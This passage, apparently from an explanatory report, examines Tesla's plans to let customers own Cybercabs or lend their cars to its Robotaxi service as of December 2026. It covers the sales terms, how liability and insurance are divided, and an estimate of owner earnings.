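The inquiry into Tesla's late crash reports affects the driving record more directly, since every rate above depends on Tesla reporting its crashes. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that a crash severe enough to destroy a car's communications may leave Tesla with no data. This weakens the figures for customers' cars, but it is less likely to hide a Robotaxi crash, because Tesla would notice that one of its own taxis had stopped responding. A late or incomplete report could still distort a record with so few serious crashes.

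## Company cars and customer-owned cars

Tesla owned every car that carried paying Robotaxi passengers up to early December 2026. It plans to keep a large fleet of its own, sell Cybercabs to individuals and fleet investors, and let existing Tesla owners lend their cars to the service for a share of the fares.

### Promises since 2019

At an investor event in April 2019, Musk predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, because a software update would convert cars that customers already had. Owners would add their cars to a Tesla network through an app, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30 percent of the fare. He estimated the gross profit at about $30,000 a year per car.

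| Date | Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020, including customers' cars | No customer's car in the service |
| October 2024 | A Cybercab for under $30,000, in production before 2027 | Production began in the second quarter of 2026, and orders opened in November at $29,990 |
| During 2025 | Owners can add their cars in 2026 | Target moved to 2027 |
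| September 2026 | Cybercabs for fleet buyers | Tesla was collecting expressions of interest |
| October 2026 | First Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year | Not started by 3 December |
| October 2026 | First customer-owned Model Ys join in the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla began looking for fleet buyers on the day Cybercabs entered service. Dow (2026), in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*, complained that this left out the customers who had bought FSD after years of talk about passive income. According to Teslarati, Tesla's form also invited interest in "mobility hubs and infrastructure", so Tesla may want partners to supply sites as well as money.

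On the October earnings call, Moravy said Tesla was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, but that all current production was going into its own fleet. Musk added that Tesla would own most Cybercabs and that the first customers would more or less be beta testers, as Hogan reported in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* described the first deliveries as a small pilot to study ownership, delivery and fleet management.

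At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected to sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and more in 2027. Levin reported that Musk also said Tesla had not finished the software an individual needs to rescue a stuck Cybercab, and that it should arrive in "a week or two". Deliveries had therefore not begun, though Tesla could still meet its year-end target.

Musk gave no date for letting Cybercab owners carry paying passengers, a service he likened to a cross between Uber and Airbnb. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) gives a target of spring 2027 for Model Ys. So someone who buys a Cybercab to run as a business could own it for months before Tesla lets them earn anything from it.

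### What a Cybercab buyer gets

Buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit, according to *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026). The car's price includes the first month of the $299 monthly subscription. In *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, Potter put the total for the car and subscription at about $65,600 over ten years. That excludes tax, insurance and electricity, but the subscription covers routine maintenance, tires and windshield replacement.

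The sales agreement gives Tesla unusual control over customer-owned cars. Muller (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab* that owners may not sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. The penalty is at least $50,000, about $20,000 more than the car costs, and Tesla can also disable the car remotely. Owners generally may not lend the car unless they ride along, though Tesla can allow exceptions through its app. They also need Tesla's authorization to use it for ride-hailing or deliveries.

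The car works only in parts of eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Tesla can redraw these areas. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) predicted in October that buyers would not be able to use the car at all. Under the November terms, that prediction is accurate for someone in Denver but too harsh for someone who lives and works in central Austin.

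If a Model Y loses its driving software, its owner can still drive it manually, but a Cybercab owner cannot because the car has no steering wheel or pedals. A car could lose the software because of a missed subscription payment, a breach of the agreement, a new service boundary, or a decision by Tesla to pause the software after a serious crash.

Government action could have the same effect. The Texas authorization covers only commercial service, so suspending it would not by itself stop private use of a Cybercab. But if the state suspended it because Tesla's software was dangerous, Tesla would find it hard to justify leaving that software on in private cars. If NHTSA ordered a recall over the missing controls, the owner might have to wait for a remedy, with a car that won't move and that can't be sold under the agreement.

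### From a supervised car to a driverless taxi

An ordinary customer's car faces more obstacles, starting with its software. Under Tesla's terms for FSD (Supervised), owners and anyone they authorize to drive are "always responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle", including any speeding tickets. Tesla has to replace this Level 2 system with a Level 4 one before the car can carry strangers with nobody driving.

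Tesla began sending FSD version 15 to North American customers on 21 November 2026. Tesla says it handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of the shareholder meeting. Without the earlier failure rate, this figure doesn't show whether the car is ready to drive alone. Tesla plans to use version 15 to bring the first customer-owned Model Ys into Robotaxi, but owners still have to supervise FSD until Tesla changes their terms.

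The car's computer also has to be powerful enough. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computer in cars whose owners had bought FSD. A car with Hardware 3 therefore does not qualify with its original computer.

The current generation is AI4, also called Hardware 4. Its successor, AI5, should have about ten times the computing power, and Tesla expects to make it in volume from around the second quarter of 2027. Robotaxi logged driverless miles in 2026, before that date, which is good evidence that AI4 is enough for the service as it now runs. The first customers' Model Ys are due in the same quarter as AI5, so they will almost certainly use AI4 too. Owners of other models have no date. Given what happened with Hardware 3, AI4 may not be enough for every city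 Tesla later adds.

Location rules out many more cars. Tesla has 1.7 million paying FSD customers worldwide, most of whom must live outside the eight cities. Musk told shareholders that Tesla has to expand carefully and confirm its cars can handle especially dangerous intersections and complicated railroad crossings, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克警告Cybercab风险* (2026), which cites CNBC.

Someone also has to clean and charge the car. Musk warned an investor who wanted to own a Cybercab that "the taxi life is a hard life" and that every kind of bodily fluid ends up on the seats. Pappas (2026), in *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*, noted that there is no driver to watch the passengers. Tesla can send a dirty car to a depot and use another, but a family might discover the mess when the car comes home and they need it for the school run. A Model Y also needs a person to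 plug it in, so an owner who is at work all day would depend on a staffed charging site.

Musk said that Tesla's staff connect to a stranded Cybercab and drive it like a radio-controlled car, but that giving everyone on the internet this ability would be dangerous. Tesla is instead developing tools for owners to free their own cars. If those tools let an owner steer from a phone, the owner would be the car's driver in SAE's terms, though not under Texas law. For paid rides, Tesla would probably have to keep this job for its own staff, since a stranded passenger can't wait for an owner who may be asleep.

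### Owner, operator, manufacturer and driver

When Tesla runs its own cars, it has almost every legal role, so the roles seldom need separating. The *owner* holds the title to the car. The *operator* is the company that runs the service. The *manufacturer* builds the car and certifies it to the federal government. The *driver* is the person or system driving at a given moment. Under Texas traffic law, the "operator" is instead the driving system, though any ticket goes to the authorization holder.

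The table applies these roles to three cars. The first arrangement exists, but the other two were still plans in December 2026, so their columns show how current law would apply to what Tesla has announced.

| | Tesla's Model Y | An investor's Cybercab in Robotaxi | A family's Model Y, lent by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Tesla | The investor | The family |
| Operator | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla, during taxi hours |
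| Manufacturer | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla |
| Driver | The driving system | The driving system | The driving system during taxi hours, a family member otherwise |
| Texas authorization | Tesla's | Tesla's, once it lists the car | Tesla's, once it lists the car |
| Insurance | Tesla | Owner for private use; no announced terms for paid rides | Family for private use; no announced terms for paid rides |
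| Traffic ticket | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla during taxi hours, the family member otherwise |
| Claims after a crash | Tesla | Tesla, and possibly the investor | Tesla, and possibly the family |
| Recall | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla |

An investor could in principle apply for a Texas authorization to run a separate service, but would have to sign the same statements about the driving system as Tesla did, and only Tesla has the evidence for them. The sales agreement also forbids paid rides without Tesla's permission, so Tesla can keep an investor out of the business even if Texas grants the authorization.

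Insurance is the largest gap. As the authorization holder, Tesla would be vouching to Texas for a policy on a car it doesn't own. Personal car policies usually exclude carrying passengers for pay, so a family that relied on one could have no coverage. At the December meeting, an investor asked whether Tesla would offer commercial insurance for Cybercabs. Musk replied that the priority was to expand their use with injuries at or close to zero, and did not offer insurance.

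The ticket rule doesn't determine who pays for injuries. An injured cyclist might sue the manufacturer for defective software, the operator for sending the car out in bad weather, or the owner for neglecting the brakes. If Tesla owns the car, it would face all three claims. If an investor owns it, Tesla could try to blame poor maintenance, though this would be harder if a Tesla subscription covered maintenance. Muller found that Tesla's agreement doesn't make clear how the company and the owner would divide liability.

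The family car is the hardest case because its driver changes during the day. Suppose a parent uses FSD (Supervised) on the way to the office, gets out at 9:00, and lets the car leave as a taxi. If the car hits a cyclist at 8:55, the parent was responsible for supervising it, but if it hits one at 9:05, nobody in the family was driving. The car may have made the same mistake with the same software in both cases, and the best evidence of which mode it was in would come from Tesla's records. Tesla's current FSD terms limit what the company will pay a customer in a dispute to one monthly subscription payment. That could make it hard for the family to recover its own losses from Tesla, though the limit does not bind the cyclist.

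The owner of a privately used Cybercab needs no authorization to ride in it, so there may be no authorization holder to ticket if the car speeds.

Recalls are simpler because the manufacturer is responsible for them whoever operates the car. But an investor, unlike a private owner, would lose fares while the car is out of service, and the federal remedies do not cover that loss.

### What an owner might earn

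Tesla has not published its terms for paid rides in customer-owned cars, so any estimate of earnings depends on assumptions. This example is for an investor's Cybercab in service 350 days a year.

| Item | Assumption | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 20,000 paid miles at $1.50 | 30,000 |
| Tesla's share | 30 percent, the top of Musk's 2019 range | −9,000 |
| Subscription | $299 a month | −3,588 |
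| Energy | 36,000 total miles at 4.5 cents | −1,620 |
| Cleaning | $10 a day | −3,500 |
| Insurance | Commercial policy | −5,000 |
| Depreciation | $25,000 over 180,000 miles | −5,000 |
| Left for the owner | | 2,292 |

The total mileage assumes that 44 percent of miles are empty, as in the study of Waymo's trips. Teslarati reports that the Cybercab has a 48 kWh battery and a range of at least 290 miles, so it uses about 0.17 kWh per mile. At 25 cents per kWh, and with some loss in charging, electricity costs about 4.5 cents a mile. The fare and the costs of cleaning and insurance are guesses.

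The car in the example drives just over 100 miles a day, which is plausible. Tesla said on 3 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, Modern Robotics reported, compared with nearly 2 million unsupervised miles at the end of September. If the two totals count the same thing, the fleet drove about 125,000 miles a day between those dates, or very roughly 100 for each car on the Texas list. But the newer total may include supervised miles, and many of the listed cars were idle.

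A profit of $2,292 is a 7.6 percent return on the car's price, before tax, parking and interest. An owner who borrowed the full price at 7 percent would pay about $2,100 in interest in the first year and have almost no profit left.

Profit depends most on the fare and the number of paid miles. Changing the fare by a third changes profit by $7,000, and changing paid miles by a third changes it by about $4,800. The same proportional change in Tesla's share changes profit by $3,000, and in insurance by about $1,700. The next table varies the fare and paid miles, keeping the share of empty miles the same and letting energy and depreciation costs change with distance.

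| Owner's annual profit | 10,000 paid miles | 20,000 paid miles | 30,000 paid miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare of $1.00 a mile | −$8,400 | −$4,700 | −$1,000 |
| Fare of $1.50 a mile | −$4,900 | $2,300 | $9,500 |
| Fare of $2.00 a mile | −$1,400 | $9,300 | $20,000 |

At $1.50 a mile, the owner breaks even at about 16,800 paid miles. To make the $30,000 that Musk mentioned in 2019, the car would need about 58,500 paid miles. Including empty trips, it would have to drive about 300 miles, its full range, every day it operates.

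A family that lends its Model Y has lower costs, because it already pays for the car. But it can offer the car only when it doesn't need it, which may exclude busy evenings and weekends. Suppose the car drives 30 paid miles on each of 250 working days, at the same fare and share. The family would receive $7,875. Cleaning at $10 a day would cost $2,500, and energy and wear at 22 cents a mile would cost about $2,950. The remaining amount, about $2,400, would have to cover any extra insurance.

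### The case for owner fleets and the doubts

Private cars are parked most of the time, and demand for taxis rises and falls sharply. A company that owned enough cars for a Saturday night or a music festival would have many of them idle on a Tuesday morning. Private owners could add their cars at peak times and withdraw them afterwards, as people do with spare rooms on Airbnb.

Tesla would also need less capital. If it sells 10,000 Cybercabs, it receives about $300 million immediately, and the buyers bear the depreciation. Customers' existing cars would cost Tesla even less. If 1 percent of the 1.7 million paying FSD customers could join, they would add 17,000 cars, about nine times the number Tesla had on the Texas list in late November.

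Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, objects that a company would keep a machine that reliably made money. Lambert compares Tesla's offer with the pitch that bankrupted MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company that had bet on Teslas becoming robotaxis. The objection is too strong as a general rule, since hotel and restaurant chains let franchisees own profitable outlets in order to grow faster. But Musk's statement that Tesla will keep most Cybercabs supports the objection to some extent. Tesla may be most willing to sell Cybercabs where it expects the lowest returns.

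The earnings example suggests a more specific worry, that Tesla can do well from a car that loses money for its owner. At $1.50 a mile, Tesla would collect $12,588 a year from its share and the subscription, over five times the owner's profit. If the fare fell to $1.00, Tesla would still collect $9,588, while the owner would lose about $4,700. Tesla would have to pay for remote staff, maintenance and software from that money, but it would not bear the loss on the car.

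Tesla would also have a strong influence on owners' earnings, because it sets the fares, decides which car gets each booking, and chooses how many more cars to build. Lower fares and a larger fleet would help passengers, and might help Tesla compete with Waymo, but both would reduce what each owner earns. A prospective buyer would want a minimum income, or at least a rule that stops Tesla from giving its own cars the best trips.

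Owners who want income sooner can rent their cars to human drivers. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives* that the rental platform Turo began letting US customers book Teslas with verified FSD (Supervised) in October 2026. The renter sits behind the wheel and supervises, so these rentals work with Level 2 software and need no Texas authorization for driverless service.
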